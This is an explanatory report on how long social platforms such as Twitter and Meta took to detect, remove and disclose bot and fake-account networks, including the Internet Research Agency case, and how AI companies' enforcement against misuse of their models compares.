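# How quickly social platforms acted against automated manipulation, and how AI companies' response to misuse compares

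## How platforms remove fake accounts, and how delay is measured

Social media companies forbid the use of accounts with false identities to manipulate what others see. Many people do it anyway, to commit fraud, make a politician look popular or sway opinion in another country. Removing their accounts is one of the companies' largest routine jobs. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, acted against 1.1 billion fake accounts on Facebook in the last three months of 2025 (Meta, 2026). Companies remove many fake accounts within minutes of their creation, but others last for months or years, sometimes even after an employee or outsider has warned the company about them.

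The speed of removal became a political question after the 2016 US presidential election, when the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company whose staff posed as Americans online, used Facebook, Twitter (now X) and other platforms to influence voters. François and douek (2021) write in *The Accidental Origins, Underappreciated Limits, and Enduring Promises of Platform Transparency Reporting* that before that election, platforms generally had no clear policy against such operations and no team formally in charge of stopping them. Platforms have since adopted policies and set up teams to do this. Companies that sell access to AI models now police their own users in a similar way, and the two jobs overlap because covert influence networks also use generative AI, as did every such network in Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026).

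### Bots, paid humans and fake engagement

Strictly, a bot is a script with no human behind it, but people also use the word for the staff of so-called troll farms, who are paid to post under invented names. Sophie Zhang, a data scientist whom Facebook hired in 2018, explained the difference to British legislators at a hearing on a law to regulate platforms (Joint Committee on the Draft Online Safety Bill, *Consideration of governments draft Online Safety Bill*, 2021). She said scripts produce a very large volume of activity but are very bad at producing anything intelligent. They are getting better at it, and in 2026 Meta reported removing a network from Israel, with 215 Facebook accounts and 1,044 Instagram accounts, in which automated accounts used AI to mass-produce comments that fitted the context.

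A bot network is a group of accounts that one operator controls, largely through software. Fake engagement means likes, comments, follows, shares or views from accounts that do not represent real interest, whether a script or a person produces them. Before the 2019 British general election, for instance, a parliamentary candidate received a large number of follows from fake accounts in Bangladesh. Zhang was sure that the follows did not affect the result, but she thought the practice was harmful where voters choose between several similar parties and take a large following as a sign of who can win.

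Whether a platform should remove fake accounts does not depend on whether their posts are true. Zhang told the committee that Facebook is right to remove tens of thousands of fake accounts even if they only spread the message that cats are adorable. A real person who writes that cats and dogs are the same species is spreading misinformation, but not using a fake account. She thought most misinformation came from real people who believed what they posted. Gleicher, then Facebook's head of cybersecurity policy, wrote in *How We Respond to Inauthentic Behavior on Our Platforms* that most of what manipulation campaigns post is not provably false and would be acceptable from a genuine audience. Real people can also look like fake accounts. During the same election campaign, identical messages of praise under Boris Johnson's Facebook posts looked like the work of bots. Zhang found that the posters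 were real Britons who thought it funny to pass for fake accounts, but her colleagues still asked her to investigate about six times.

Since 2018, Facebook has used the term "coordinated inauthentic behavior" for groups of accounts that work together to mislead people about who is behind them. Other companies define the category differently. François and douek found that Twitter's public archive included only operations that Twitter could tie to a state, and that Google never defined its category precisely. One network can therefore appear in one company's reports and be missing from another's, even though both companies removed it.

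### From signup to takedown

Enforcement begins at signup. In June 2018 Twitter announced that new users would have to confirm an email address or phone number, and said that new checks on its older signup systems were already stopping more than 50,000 spam registrations a day. If an existing account behaves oddly, for example by posting the same hashtag at exceptional volume, automated systems challenge it. The owner may have to enter a phone number or solve a reCAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to tell people from software. The test is simple for a real owner but difficult or costly for someone running accounts in bulk (NDTV, 2019). Until the owner passes, Twitter can make the account read-only, so that it cannot post and does not count as anyone's follower. Suspension is a harsher step. Software passes complex cases to staff.

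Meta says in its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* that it blocks millions of attempts to create fake accounts every day and detects millions more, "often within minutes after creation".

Investigations are slower than automated detection. The software judges an account by its own behavior, whereas investigators have to establish that many accounts belong together and, if they can, who controls them. They then remove the whole network at once, which is called a takedown. According to François and douek, such investigations routinely took months in the first years after 2016, and one company's findings often came to light only after another had published its own. Secrecy further delays public disclosure, as when Reddit said in 2018 that it had kept quiet so as not to "tip our hand".

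Twitter suspended some accounts within days and others only after years. Pierri, Luceri and colleagues (2022), in *How does Twitter account moderation work?*, followed accounts that tweeted about Russia's invasion of Ukraine and later checked which ones Twitter had suspended. About 42% of the suspended accounts had opened during the nine weeks of data collection, many of them only days before Twitter removed them. Older accounts lasted longer, even when the analysis accounted for how much they tweeted. An earlier study they cite found that over 60% of about two million suspended accounts had been active for more than two years.

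A takedown does not always end an operation. *Information Operations in Turkey* (2021) traced accounts that interacted with, or resembled, a Turkish network that Twitter had already removed. A year after the researchers first collected these accounts, Twitter had suspended 2,454 of them (about 31%). This suggests that the first takedown missed a good part of the operation, but it does not show how much survived, because some of the remaining accounts may have been ordinary users.

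Announcing a takedown is the last step, and company policy sets its timing. Under the rules that Gleicher set out in October 2019, Facebook would immediately announce the takedown of any foreign or government operation, or of any operation that touched an election or posed imminent harm. It would announce takedowns of other domestic networks in a regular report. Facebook did not separately announce removals of spam and most fake engagement, but counted them in the totals in its transparency report, a company's periodic publication of enforcement figures. Companies publish case studies in what the industry calls a threat report.

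### Five dates and the lags between them

To say how slow a company was, one needs five dates. Outsiders rarely have more than two or three.

| Date | What happens | Where to look for it |
|---|---|---|
| Start | The operators begin to use the accounts | Outside tests, in which researchers buy fake engagement themselves and so know the day; tracking studies; court files |
| First signal | An alert, a tip or an employee's note reaches the company | Employees' disclosures, internal documents, testimony, the records of whoever sent the tip |
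| Decision | Someone with authority resolves to act | Internal documents, testimony |
| Action | The company locks or removes the accounts | Company reports; researchers who are watching the accounts |
| Disclosure | The company tells the public, the victims or the authorities | The announcement itself; police and government records |

Detection lag runs from the start of the manipulation to the first signal, and decision lag runs from that signal to the action. Their sum is the response lag. Disclosure lag runs from the action to the day the company tells anyone outside. The date of the decision splits the decision lag into time spent deciding and time spent carrying out the decision. Outsiders seldom see this split unless someone talks, as Zhang did about the nine months Facebook took to open an investigation into a network favoring the president of Honduras. The trigger is whatever prompted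 the action, which may be the company's own systems, a tip, a press report, a government request or a hearing.

A recent case shows how many dates can be missing from disclosures. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), published on August 25, describes the International Burke Institute, a supposed think tank that ranked countries by "sovereignty" and flattered Russia. Someone registered its website in February 2025. OpenAI says it "recently" banned the ChatGPT accounts that promoted the institute, but gives no date for the ban or the first signal. Meta says a tip from OpenAI led it to remove 24 accounts and Pages belonging to the same operation, but dates neither the tip nor the removal. Eighteen months passed between the website's registration and OpenAI's announcement. If the operation began with the website, OpenAI's response lag and disclosure lag together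 total at most 18 months. The operators may have started using ChatGPT much later, in which case OpenAI was quicker than that figure implies.

An account's creation date is public on many platforms, but it can be a poor starting point for measuring delay, because an account may not misbehave until long afterwards. *Analyzing Activity and Suspension Patterns of Twitter Bots Attacking Turkish Twitter Trends* (2023) found that, among the bots Twitter had not yet suspended, 65% began their attacks more than a year after they were created. In 2026 Meta removed about 575,000 mostly dormant accounts from Pakistan, which it thinks their makers were storing for later use, since an aged account arouses less suspicion. In such cases, measuring from creation would count as delay a year or more in which the platform had nothing to detect. The date on which a platform acted can also be hard to establish.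 Twitter's data feed did not show when an account lost access, so Pierri and colleagues used the last tweet by or to the account as a stand-in.

### The networks that nobody caught

Suppose ten bot networks start on the same day. The platform removes six after two months, and the other four are still running at month 12. If the platform knows only about the six, it can truthfully report an average removal time of two months. But the ten networks have run for an average of (6 × 2 + 4 × 12) ÷ 10, or six months, and that average will rise until the other four are removed.

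If the company then finds the remaining four at month 14, its next report will show an average of 14 months for that year's cases, seven times the previous figure, even though its detection improved. An average over caught networks may rise or fall for reasons that have little to do with speed. A better measure is the share of networks still running after one month, six months and a year, calculated from a list compiled without regard to which were caught. In the example, 40% are still running after a year. Such a list is hard to compile because the company does not know what it has missed and outsiders see only part of the platform.

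Researchers have sometimes measured this delay on a small scale. *Under the Shadow of Sunshine* (2018) tracked about 1,900 spam accounts on five social networks and checked six months later which were gone. Of the accounts that the networks suspended, about 35% were suspended within a day of their first post, and the longest-lasting one stayed up for 158 days. These figures make enforcement look faster than it was, because they leave out the 68.7% of accounts that never lost access.

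Companies' headline rates have the same gap. On its *Scam Protection Center* page, Meta says it found 99.9% of the fake accounts it removed from Facebook in the last quarter of 2025 before anyone reported them. That rate leaves out fake accounts Meta did not remove, and Meta estimates that fake accounts still made up about 5% of Facebook's daily users in that quarter. Takedowns of whole networks have no denominator, as François and douek point out, because nobody outside the companies knows how many campaigns existed. A company can also label more or less of its work as a takedown.

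### Five explanations of delay

More than one explanation may hold for the same network, but they predict different patterns in the dates.

Delays may occur because fake accounts are hard to detect. Operators use proxy servers to hide their location, and a dormant account posts nothing for software to classify. If this is the main cause, most of the delay should come before the first signal, removal should follow soon after it, and skilled operators should last longer than clumsy ones. But a company that never looks will also have a long detection lag, so the lag alone doesn't show that detection is hard. Zhang, who searched the whole world for political networks in her spare time, found most of her cases in poorer countries and took that as a sign of how much easy work remained there.

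Removing fake accounts may also lower a company's reported user numbers, and with them its revenue. Since 2018 Twitter has taken locked accounts out of follower counts almost immediately, and it drops the accounts it catches from its active-user figures, so celebrities and shareholders can see a large purge. If this explains the delay, staff know about the accounts but hesitate to remove them. The delay would then come after the first signal and grow with the number of users at stake, so it should hardly affect small political networks. Zhang doubted that anyone had thought about losing users in the Honduras case, which involved a few thousand fake accounts on a platform with two or three billion users.

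If a platform had too few staff, or staff with other priorities, cases would queue, and those from the countries that matter least to the business would wait longest. The delay could come before or after the first signal, and it should shrink when the team grows. Zhang called the teams that investigate and remove networks "chronically underresourced". François and douek cite reporting and outside analysis suggesting that platforms' choices of which campaigns to pursue are biased by geography and toward cases that matter for public relations.

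If political or legal caution causes delays, a network tied to a powerful figure should last longer than a similar network in the same country without such ties. A queue of cases would delay both. Zhang told the committee that she had seen this pattern, and that fake accounts with no direct tie to a political figure were often easier to remove. She also described a conflict of interest at Facebook, where the people who decided how to enforce the rules were also responsible for maintaining good relations with politicians.

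If outside pressure drives enforcement, action should cluster after press reports, tips and hearings, while networks that no outsider complains about should continue operating. According to Zhang, most Facebook investigations began with an outside report, and a complainant could get results by threatening to go to *The New York Times*. A tip counts as pressure if the company already had a signal on file, but as detection if it provides information the company lacked, as OpenAI's tip did for Meta. People who send tips are not always neutral. François and douek recount that the French government sent Facebook evidence of a Russian campaign in Africa while people associated with the French military were running fake accounts there.

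### How an AI company watches for misuse

An AI company sees what people ask its model to do, but often not what they do with the answer. Its enforcement steps are otherwise similar to a social platform's. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes automated classifiers that flag worrying conversations, trained staff who read them in context, and bans that can extend to the same person's other accounts. Serious cases get a deeper investigation, and where there is an "imminent and credible" risk of harm to others, OpenAI notifies the police, which is known as a referral. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also looks for operations that seem harmless one request at a time. *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes software that summarizes each interaction, then examines the summaries together for signs of trouble across the account. Anthropic's investigators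 also follow leads from partners and public sources, according to its *Threat Intelligence* page. The company reports in *System Trust and Reporting* that it banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026 and reversed 42,000 bans on appeal, but it does not report how long the banned accounts had been running.

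## What the platforms' own reports show about timing

Platforms' takedown announcements usually give the number of accounts and the country the accounts came from, and sometimes what led investigators to them. They seldom give the date of the first sign of manipulation, though comparing a company's statements from different months can narrow it down. This works best for 2018, when Congress and the press were pushing Twitter and Facebook for figures.

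### Twitter's purge of 2018

On January 27, 2018, *The New York Times* published *The Follower Factory* (Confessore, Dance and colleagues, 2018), an investigation of Devumi, an American company that sold followers and retweets. The *Times* estimated that Devumi drew on at least 3.5 million automated accounts and had supplied customers with more than 200 million Twitter followers. At least 55,000 of the accounts copied the names, photographs or other details of real users, some of them minors.

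Twitter reacted within days. Pulse Kenya's *Twitter Followers Vanish Amid Inquiries Into Fake Accounts* reports that dozens of prominent users lost more than a million followers between them. According to the Online Journalism Awards' page on *The Follower Factory* (2018), Twitter shut more than a million fake accounts, and prominent users lost tens of millions of followers as a result. The million lost followers in the first report could have come from fewer than 20,000 accounts, because Devumi sold each account many times, about 57 times on average if the newspaper's estimates are right. Even a million accounts would be less than a third of Devumi's estimated stock. Neither count includes the age of the accounts.

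CJR's *Twitter has been ignoring its fake account problem for years* (2018) describes a security researcher who bought 90,000 followers in 2012 and found 20 eBay sellers and 58 websites selling them. Similar stories appeared in 2013 and 2014. Counting from 2012, Twitter took more than five years to act. That overstates its decision lag on Devumi, because an article about sellers in general does not identify one seller's bots. But Twitter could have bought followers itself and checked which accounts it received. The newspaper's reporters also thought Twitter's security systems should easily have detected the statistical patterns they found, which would mean the delay came from Twitter not looking.

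The Devumi story prompted the removal of Devumi's accounts, but it did not start that year's wider purge. Twitter said in a written statement that its systems challenged 3.2 million suspicious accounts a week in September 2017, 6.4 million in December and 9.9 million in May 2018. The weekly number had therefore doubled before the newspaper published its story, and it rose another 55% by May. The Washington Times (2018), summarizing a report in *The Washington Post*, linked the increase to October 2017, when Twitter told congressional investigators that Russian operatives had exploited its platform.

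In May and June 2018 Twitter suspended more than 70 million accounts, over a million a day and more than twice the rate of the previous October. The *Post* obtained these figures and Twitter confirmed them. *Twitter Purges Over 70 Million Fake Accounts* (Adams) reports that 13 million of the suspensions came in a single weekend in mid-May. So many suspensions suggest either that suspicious accounts had piled up or that Twitter had just learned to recognize a whole class of them. Twitter's June announcement fits both explanations. It said Twitter would soon challenge many accounts it had caught while investigating misuse of an old part of its signup process. Most of them had followed well-known accounts in bulk. Twitter did not say when the misuse began.

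Twitter's policy changed along with its detection. Del Harvey, then the company's vice president for trust and safety, told the *Post* that one of the biggest shifts was in how Twitter weighed one person's free expression against that expression's power to silence others. Twitter may therefore have already known about some of the accounts it suspended in 2018 but left them up under the older policy. The closest measure of speed in Twitter's figures is the number of spam reports from users, which fell from about 25,000 a day in March 2018 to about 17,000, according to a company statement quoted by 9to5Mac. Reports could have fallen because Twitter was removing spam before people saw it, or because people had given up reporting it.

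The purge alarmed investors because the 70 million suspended accounts equaled about a fifth of Twitter's 336 million active users. On the Monday after the *Post*'s report, the shares fell by as much as 9.8% and closed more than 5% down, according to Fox Business' *Twitter stock falls as company tackles fake accounts*. Axios' *Twitter says its user totals already reflect recent account cleanup* (2018) quotes the reply of Ned Segal, the chief financial officer. He said most of the suspended accounts had never been counted in the reported totals, because they had been inactive for 30 days or more or because Twitter had caught them at signup. This is plausible. Twitter estimated that fewer than 5% of its active users, or 16.8 million, were fake or spam accounts, so it could hardly have suspended 70 million of them in two months.

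Segal's two reasons imply very different speeds. An account that Twitter stops at signup has lasted minutes, whereas one that has been silent for 30 days has existed for at least a month, perhaps for years, and may have been used for manipulation before it fell silent. Segal did not say how many of the 70 million accounts fell into each group, so the total could reflect fast work or a late clear-out. By his account, most of these suspensions did not reduce Twitter's reported user numbers, so the company had little reason to tolerate these accounts to protect those numbers. The fall in the share price shows why managers might still have been nervous about a large purge.

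In July 2018 Twitter extended its removal of locked accounts from follower counts to include those it had locked "over the years" after sudden changes in behavior (Twitter's *Confidence in Follower Counts*). The change cut the platform's combined follower count by about 6% (WHYY's *Twitter is removing millions of fake followers from users' lists*). Customers who had bought followers thus kept the higher counts long after Twitter had acted against the accounts. Judging Twitter's speed by follower counts would date its action against these accounts to July 2018, although much of it came earlier.

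### The tip before the 2018 midterms

Facebook's most precisely dated takedown of 2018 began two days before the US midterm elections. According to *Election Update* (Gleicher, 2018), US law enforcement contacted Facebook on Sunday evening, November 4, about activity that might have foreign links, and Facebook "immediately blocked" about 30 Facebook accounts and 85 Instagram accounts. Facebook announced the takedown on Monday evening, according to *Facebook blocks 115 accounts for alleged 'inauthentic behavior' ahead of midterm elections* (Allen, 2018). It published no clock times, but it must have blocked the accounts within about 24 hours of the tip.

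A week later Gleicher (2018), in *More Information About Last Week's Takedowns*, identified the agency as the FBI and gave final totals of 36 Facebook accounts, 6 Pages and 99 Instagram accounts. Most of them were created after mid-2017. About 1.25 million people followed at least one of the Instagram accounts, just over 600,000 of them in the United States. So the decision lag was a day at most, while the detection lag may have been as long as 16 months. The detection lag was shorter if the operators let the accounts age before using them. If Facebook had noticed some of the accounts before the FBI wrote, the detection lag was also shorter and the decision lag was longer. Facebook's statements do not make clear whether it had, and it corrected the date it first gave for the tip.

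Gleicher said Facebook needed the FBI because law enforcement can draw connections outside the platform that Facebook cannot see. Other outsiders supplied leads that year too. In July, FireEye, a security company that worked for Facebook, alerted it to a network from Iran, and the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, helped with a takedown. These cases suggest that networks are hard to detect from the inside, but a company that searches little would also depend on tips.

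Facebook normally investigates before it blocks accounts, but before the midterms it blocked them first. Gleicher wrote that the company would usually have been further along in its investigation before announcing anything. Acting early meant that Facebook missed some accounts, which it found over the following week. Some of these came from a list published on election day by a website claiming ties to the Internet Research Agency. Facebook had already blocked most of the Instagram accounts on the list and then blocked the rest. Gleicher also wrote that every additional partner in an investigation makes it harder to act at the same moment. Some of the usual delay is therefore deliberate, since a company that waits can remove more of a network at once, but Facebook was able to skip the wait when it thought the occasion important enough.

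### Facebook's promise to announce foreign operations at once

Under its 2019 rules, Facebook committed to announcing foreign and government operations as soon as it removed them. Gleicher called such operations "particularly egregious" and said that Facebook would also remove everything else on its platform belonging to the people and organizations behind them. If Facebook kept its promise on announcements, the disclosure lag for these cases would be close to zero, and outsiders could treat the announcement date as the takedown date.

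Meta's list of its threat disruptions (Meta, 2024) has more than 20 separate announcements for 2019 alone. Meta started publishing monthly reports in March 2020 and quarterly ones in April 2022, while separate announcements became rare. The list has two for 2024, about Iran in August and Moldova in October.

The gaps between Meta's threat reports grew in 2025. Meta published none that August because it was changing the format (Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025)), and the next one, in December, covered two quarters. Meta then moved to publishing twice a year from 2026. In its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), it attributed the change to increased regulatory reporting, including the half-yearly reports that the European Union requires. A later version of the list, updated on May 14, 2026 (Meta, 2026), has no threat reports between May and December 2025 and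 only one after that, from March 2026.

An Iranian operation shows how far this departs from the 2019 promise. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the operation began targeting English speakers in the summer of 2025, and Meta disrupted it in the last quarter of that year. Meta published the case on March 11, 2026, between 10 and 23 weeks after acting. The delay was potentially more serious in Hungary, where a Russian network of 6 Facebook accounts and 4 Pages attacked the opposition before the April 2026 election. Meta removed the network before the vote but described it in a report released on August 27, as Axios' *Meta disrupts Iran-linked AI operation targeting politicians, journalists* (2026) confirms. The list as it stood in May has no separate announcement of the takedown. Under the 2019 rule, it qualified for immediate publication both because the operation was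 foreign and because it targeted an election.

Half-yearly reports give investigators time to finish their work and compare cases before they publish. But a company can still issue a short notice sooner, as Facebook did the day before the midterms, when its investigation was one day old.

### What Meta's threat reports date

Meta's two threat reports of 2026 are detailed about methods, audiences and advertising budgets. Their dates are patchier, as the following cases show.

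| Operation | Start | First signal | Action | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iranian network aimed at English speakers | Summer 2025 | Not given | October to December 2025 | March 11, 2026 |
| Network run from Iran and Germany, aimed at Azerbaijan | 2022 | Not given | Not given | March 11, 2026 |
| Russian network aimed at sub-Saharan Africa | August 2025 | Not given | Not given | March 11, 2026 |
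| Russian network aimed at Hungary | Some Pages created months ahead | Not given | Before the April 2026 election | August 27, 2026 |
| Militant group on the Afghan-Pakistani border | Not given | Second half of 2025 | September 2025 | By August 27, 2026 |

Most of the rough start dates come from Meta's *H1 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026), and they put bounds on how long some operations ran. If Meta removed the network aimed at Azerbaijan after the period its previous report covered, the operation had run for at least two years and nine months and at most a little over four years. It had 367 Facebook accounts and 360 Instagram accounts when Meta removed it. The Iranian network aimed at English speakers lasted at most about six months, and Meta says it caught the operation in its infancy. But Meta also traces the operation to X, where it had begun in 2024, so an earlier signal existed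 there.

The militant group's case is the only one that shows roughly how long Meta could have taken to act after finding a network. Meta says it identified the network in the second half of 2025 and disabled about 1,600 accounts, Pages and groups in September, so it took three months at most. The August report gives no dates that would allow a similar estimate for the nine influence operations it describes as numbered case studies, and it doesn't say when any of them began. Meta says how it found four of the nine, three through its own investigations and one through OpenAI's tip about the International Burke Institute. Something outside Meta may also have prompted the internal investigations, since Meta must have had some reason to open them.

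Companies also share tips with each other. Meta began investigating a network that it attributes to the Pakistani military's media wing after another company shared information. Meta gave OpenAI its findings on the Russian network in Africa, and OpenAI then removed the operators from its services.

When a campaign stops and later resumes, the measured response time depends on which start date is used. Doppelganger, a Russian campaign that spoofs websites and floods platforms with advertisements, went quiet in late January 2026 and returned in March to target Hungary. Meta removed the new activity before the election, within weeks of its return. But Meta had publicly tied Doppelganger to a Russian public relations firm in 2022, so the campaign as a whole has lasted for years. The shorter figure measures how quickly Meta spots a new wave, and the longer one measures whether removal stops the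 people behind it. Meta says that its systems block most Doppelganger advertisements before anyone sees them and that disruption rarely eliminates a threat.

### What European law makes platforms publish

The European rules that Meta cited are in the Digital Services Act, which also sets the minimum that other platforms must publish. Very large platforms, including X, TikTok and YouTube, must issue periodic transparency reports with figures on removals, appeals, the use of automation and the time they take to act. They must also send the European Commission's Transparency Database a "statement of reasons" for each moderation decision. Since February 2024, the duty to state reasons has covered platforms of every size, including Reddit. The totals in the transparency reports can't show when a bot network began. The individual statements give a better indication, because each one records when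 the content or account was created and when the platform acted.

Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2025), in *The DSA Transparency Database*, analyzed all 353 million statements that eight social platforms filed in the database's first 100 days, from September 25, 2023 to January 2, 2024. For each decision, they counted the whole days from the creation date to the date of action. They compared the results with the platforms' own transparency reports.

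| Platform | Statements filed (millions) | Time from creation to action |
|---|---|---|
| X | 0.47 | Same day in every case |
| TikTok | 184.8 | Same day in 89% |
| LinkedIn | 0.04 | Within 7 days in 89.8% |
| Instagram | 8.1 | Within 7 days in 81.7% |
| Snapchat | 1.1 | Within 7 days in 81.4%, over 30 days in 14.1% |
| Facebook | 79.1 | Within 7 days in 72%, over 30 days in 21.5% |
| YouTube | 19.3 | 15 to 30 days in 17.5%, over 30 days in 70.7% |
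| Pinterest | 60.3 | Same day in 17.5%, over 30 days in 70.8% |

The table is a poor guide to which platforms acted fastest. YouTube's statements mostly concerned advertisements, while more than half of Facebook's and Instagram's concerned whole accounts. A post's creation date is the day it was published, but an account's is the day it was registered. A five-year-old account that hackers took over yesterday and Facebook removed today would therefore appear as a five-year delay. The database had no specific way to mark an account as the target of a decision, so Trujillo and colleagues could not separate the two kinds of delay. Like a company's own averages, the figures also leave out everything the platforms never caught.

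The database has a field for the source of a platform's information, such as a notice from an outside organization, which partly shows what prompted the platform to act. But it does not record the day the information arrived, so a platform that waited a month to act on a warning would look the same as one that took a month to notice the problem.

In all of its roughly 466,000 statements, X reported that it acted on the day the content appeared and used no automation to find the problem or decide on it. X also labeled 99.8% of the moderated content as synthetic media, the category for material such as AI-generated images. Trujillo and colleagues considered it very implausible that X acted the same day without automation. X's software may have filled several fields with fixed values, or entered the date of action in both date fields, but the data cannot confirm that.

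X's transparency report contradicts its filings in the database. For 54 days that partly overlap with the audit, X reported about two million actions against accounts and said that it had automated 74.3% of them. About 1.89 million of the actions were for platform manipulation and spam, the category that includes bot networks. Only 6.58% of X's statements in the database, about 31,000 in 100 days, concerned restrictions on accounts. Most of X's enforcement against bots in that period is therefore missing from the only public record that would have dated each case.

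## What executives told Congress about the Russian campaign of 2016

In 2017 and 2018, lawyers and executives from Facebook, Twitter and Google had to explain to Congress how the Internet Research Agency had used their platforms. Companies choose what goes into their own reports, but here the committees chose the questions, and lying to Congress is a crime. The testimony and the Senate investigation that drew on it contain dates and counts that the companies had not volunteered.

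### From the first accounts to the first admission

Most of the early dates below come from the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Russian Active Measures Campaigns and Interference in the 2016 U.S. Election* (2019). The rest come mainly from the companies' own statements.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2009 | The agency or a predecessor starts posting on Twitter, mostly in Russian |
| 2013 | Its accounts start tweeting in English to Americans |
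| January 2015 | The agency first posts on Facebook and Instagram |
| April and June 2015 | *The Guardian* and *The New York Times Magazine* publish investigations of the agency |
| 2015 | Twitter finds some of the agency's accounts |
| 2016 | Facebook removes one of the agency's Pages, and the agency opens a replacement |
| September 2016 | The Tennessee Republican Party begins reporting an impostor account to Twitter |
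| November 8, 2016 | Election day |
| September 6, 2017 | Facebook tells committee staff, then the public, about 470 accounts and Pages |
| September 28, 2017 | Twitter publishes its first count of linked accounts |
| October 31 and November 1, 2017 | Company lawyers testify in the Senate |
| September 5, 2018 | Jack Dorsey, Twitter's chief executive, testifies |

By late 2017, about four years after the agency's first English tweets, Twitter had suspended all the agency accounts it knew of. Facebook took just over two and a half years to respond, since the agency's Pages were still posting in August 2017.

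Twitter's first signal is harder to date. According to the statements collected in *Social Media Influences in the 2016 US Elections* (2017), Sean Edgett, Twitter's acting general counsel, said the company had found some of the accounts as early as 2015 and had suspended many of them without connecting them to a Russian election campaign. A former employee says he also raised a warning inside Twitter that year. If those finds count as the first signal, Twitter's decision lag was about two years. If the first signal came only when someone at Twitter understood that the accounts belonged together, nearly all the delay was detection lag. Either way, reporters had described the agency's work in 2015, so both companies could have looked for its accounts more than a year before the election.

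The account @TEN_GOP posed as the Tennessee Republican Party, and the real party reported it to Twitter three times between September 2016 and August 2017, when Twitter finally closed it. By then it had 152,099 followers, about 11 times as many as the party's own account, and its original tweets had drawn more than 67 million views within a week of posting. Senator Dianne Feinstein asked why this had taken 11 months. Edgett (2018), in *Sean Edgett's Answers to Questions for the Record*, conceded that Twitter should have acted sooner but gave no reason for the delay. A failure to detect the account does not explain it, because the party had reported the account, as Twitter's rules ask victims of impersonation to do. Twitter may have had too few people reading reports or hesitated to close an account with a large political following.

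Before the 2016 election, Facebook watched for Russian activity but focused mainly on hackers. Colin Stretch, its general counsel, testified that its security team had caught accounts tied to Russian military intelligence before the election and reported threats to law enforcement. In October 2016 Facebook disabled about 5.8 million fake accounts in the United States, but it had not yet updated its software to reflect what it later learned about fake accounts that focused on social and political issues. When it published a paper on political manipulation in April 2017, it still had not found the agency's network. Stretch said that press reports and statements by congressional leaders then prompted Facebook to examine its advertising. The delay mattered because 56% of the views of the agency's advertisements came after election day.

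The US government did little to shorten the platforms' delay. In October 2016 an FBI contractor analyzed a pro-Russian network of 13 Twitter accounts with about 1.5 million followers between them, but the Senate Intelligence Committee found no sign that anyone had told Twitter before the election. The intelligence agencies' public assessment of January 2017 mentioned the Internet Research Agency only in passing.

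### How Twitter's count grew

Twitter began its first count with a list of roughly 450 accounts that Facebook had shared. It matched 22 of them to accounts on its own platform, and from those it found another 179, according to Twitter's *Update Russian Interference in 2016 Election Bots and Misinformation*. The figures drew criticism, as the headline of SiliconANGLE's *Twitter slammed for 'inadequate' response to Russian misinformation ads* (2017) shows. Pullen (2017), in *Russia Investigation*, complained that Twitter had left out important details, such as the topics that RT, the Russian state broadcaster, had promoted in its advertisements.

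The count then rose each time Twitter reported back to Congress:

| Date | Accounts linked to the agency | Other automated accounts with Russian links |
|---|---|---|
| September 28, 2017 | 201 | Not given |
| October 31 and November 1, 2017 | 2,752 | 36,746 |
| January 19, 2018 | 3,814 | 50,258 |
| September 5, 2018 | 3,843 | 50,258 |

The number of agency accounts Twitter had identified grew almost 14-fold in about five weeks. Edgett told the committee that Twitter had identified the 2,752 accounts through information from third parties. In written answers, he described a search of the whole platform for accounts that behaved like known agency accounts or shared identifying details with them. Twitter found thousands of accounts within weeks, so the search cannot have been very hard once it had examples to start from and a committee was waiting for the result.

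The higher counts were not final either. Twitter (2018) later added a correction saying it had wrongly attributed 228 accounts to Russia and now linked them to Venezuela, which would leave about 3,600. New accounts also kept appearing, although Edgett wrote in January 2018 that Twitter had taken steps to block registrations related to the agency accounts it had suspended. In March the company found 18 more, all registered after the 2016 election (Dorsey, 2018, *Testimony of Jack Dorsey*). That month @wokeluisa, an agency account that posed as a Black student in New York, drew 37,000 retweets with one post.

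Users learned of the campaign later than Congress did. In January 2018, more than 14 months after the election, Twitter began emailing Americans who had followed, liked or retweeted the agency's accounts. It had notified about 1.4 million people by the end of the month.

### Ten weeks of tweets

Twitter arrived at the figure of 50,258 automated accounts through a review it designed itself. It examined tweets posted between September 1 and November 15, 2016, more than 16 billion excluding retweets, and marked 189 million as related to the election. It used signals such as the timing of tweets to find accounts that had posted automatically. Twitter counted an account as Russian-linked if it met any one of several criteria, such as a Russian email address, Cyrillic letters in the display name or a single login from a Russian internet address.

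These criteria could catch innocent people, such as a Russian emigrant who automated a news feed, and miss operators who hid behind proxy servers. Edgett acknowledged that nearly 12% of the tweets created during the election came from accounts whose location Twitter could not determine.

The choice of dates had a larger effect. The agency had been tweeting to Americans since 2013, and its activity on Twitter rose by 52% after election day. Its accounts posted 175,993 tweets during the ten weeks, less than 2% of the 10.4 million that Twitter later gave the Senate Intelligence Committee. Many of the rest were in Russian and aimed at Russians, but the review still covered at most about 6% of the agency's English tweets. By Twitter's count, only 8.4% of the agency's tweets in those weeks concerned the election, so filtering for election tweets would miss most of its activity.

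Twitter's review found that its software had flagged 23,601 of the 50,258 accounts (47%) in 2016, a kind of measurement that companies rarely publish. Flagging hid an account's tweets from search results and kept them out of trending topics, but it did not remove the account, and followers could still see the tweets.

### The comparison with terrorist accounts

Twitter had done much better against terrorist accounts. According to Edgett, its own software found about a third of the terrorist accounts it removed in early 2016. The share was 74% for the whole of 2016 and 95% in 2017, and Twitter suspended about 75% of those accounts before they had sent a tweet. Senator Patrick Leahy compared the 95% with the roughly half of Russian bots that Twitter had caught in real time, and asked whether the company could do more. Edgett gave the new total of 50,258. He said that Twitter acted against an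 average of four million automated accounts every week and listed improvements since the election, but he did not explain why the two rates differed.

The 95%, like Meta's 99.9%, leaves out accounts that the company never removed, whereas the 47% is a share of the accounts found in a later, better search. A similar search for old terrorist accounts would probably have produced a figure below 95%.

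The rise from a third to 95% is more informative. It took less than two years, and Edgett credited it partly to adapting software that Twitter had already built against spam. The company had also enlarged the teams that read users' reports. So Twitter could build detection for a particular kind of account when it chose to. It launched a comparable effort against political manipulation only after the election, apparently because it had given that problem a lower priority. Edgett wrote that nearly all of Twitter's engineering, product and design staff worked on it at the beginning of 2017.

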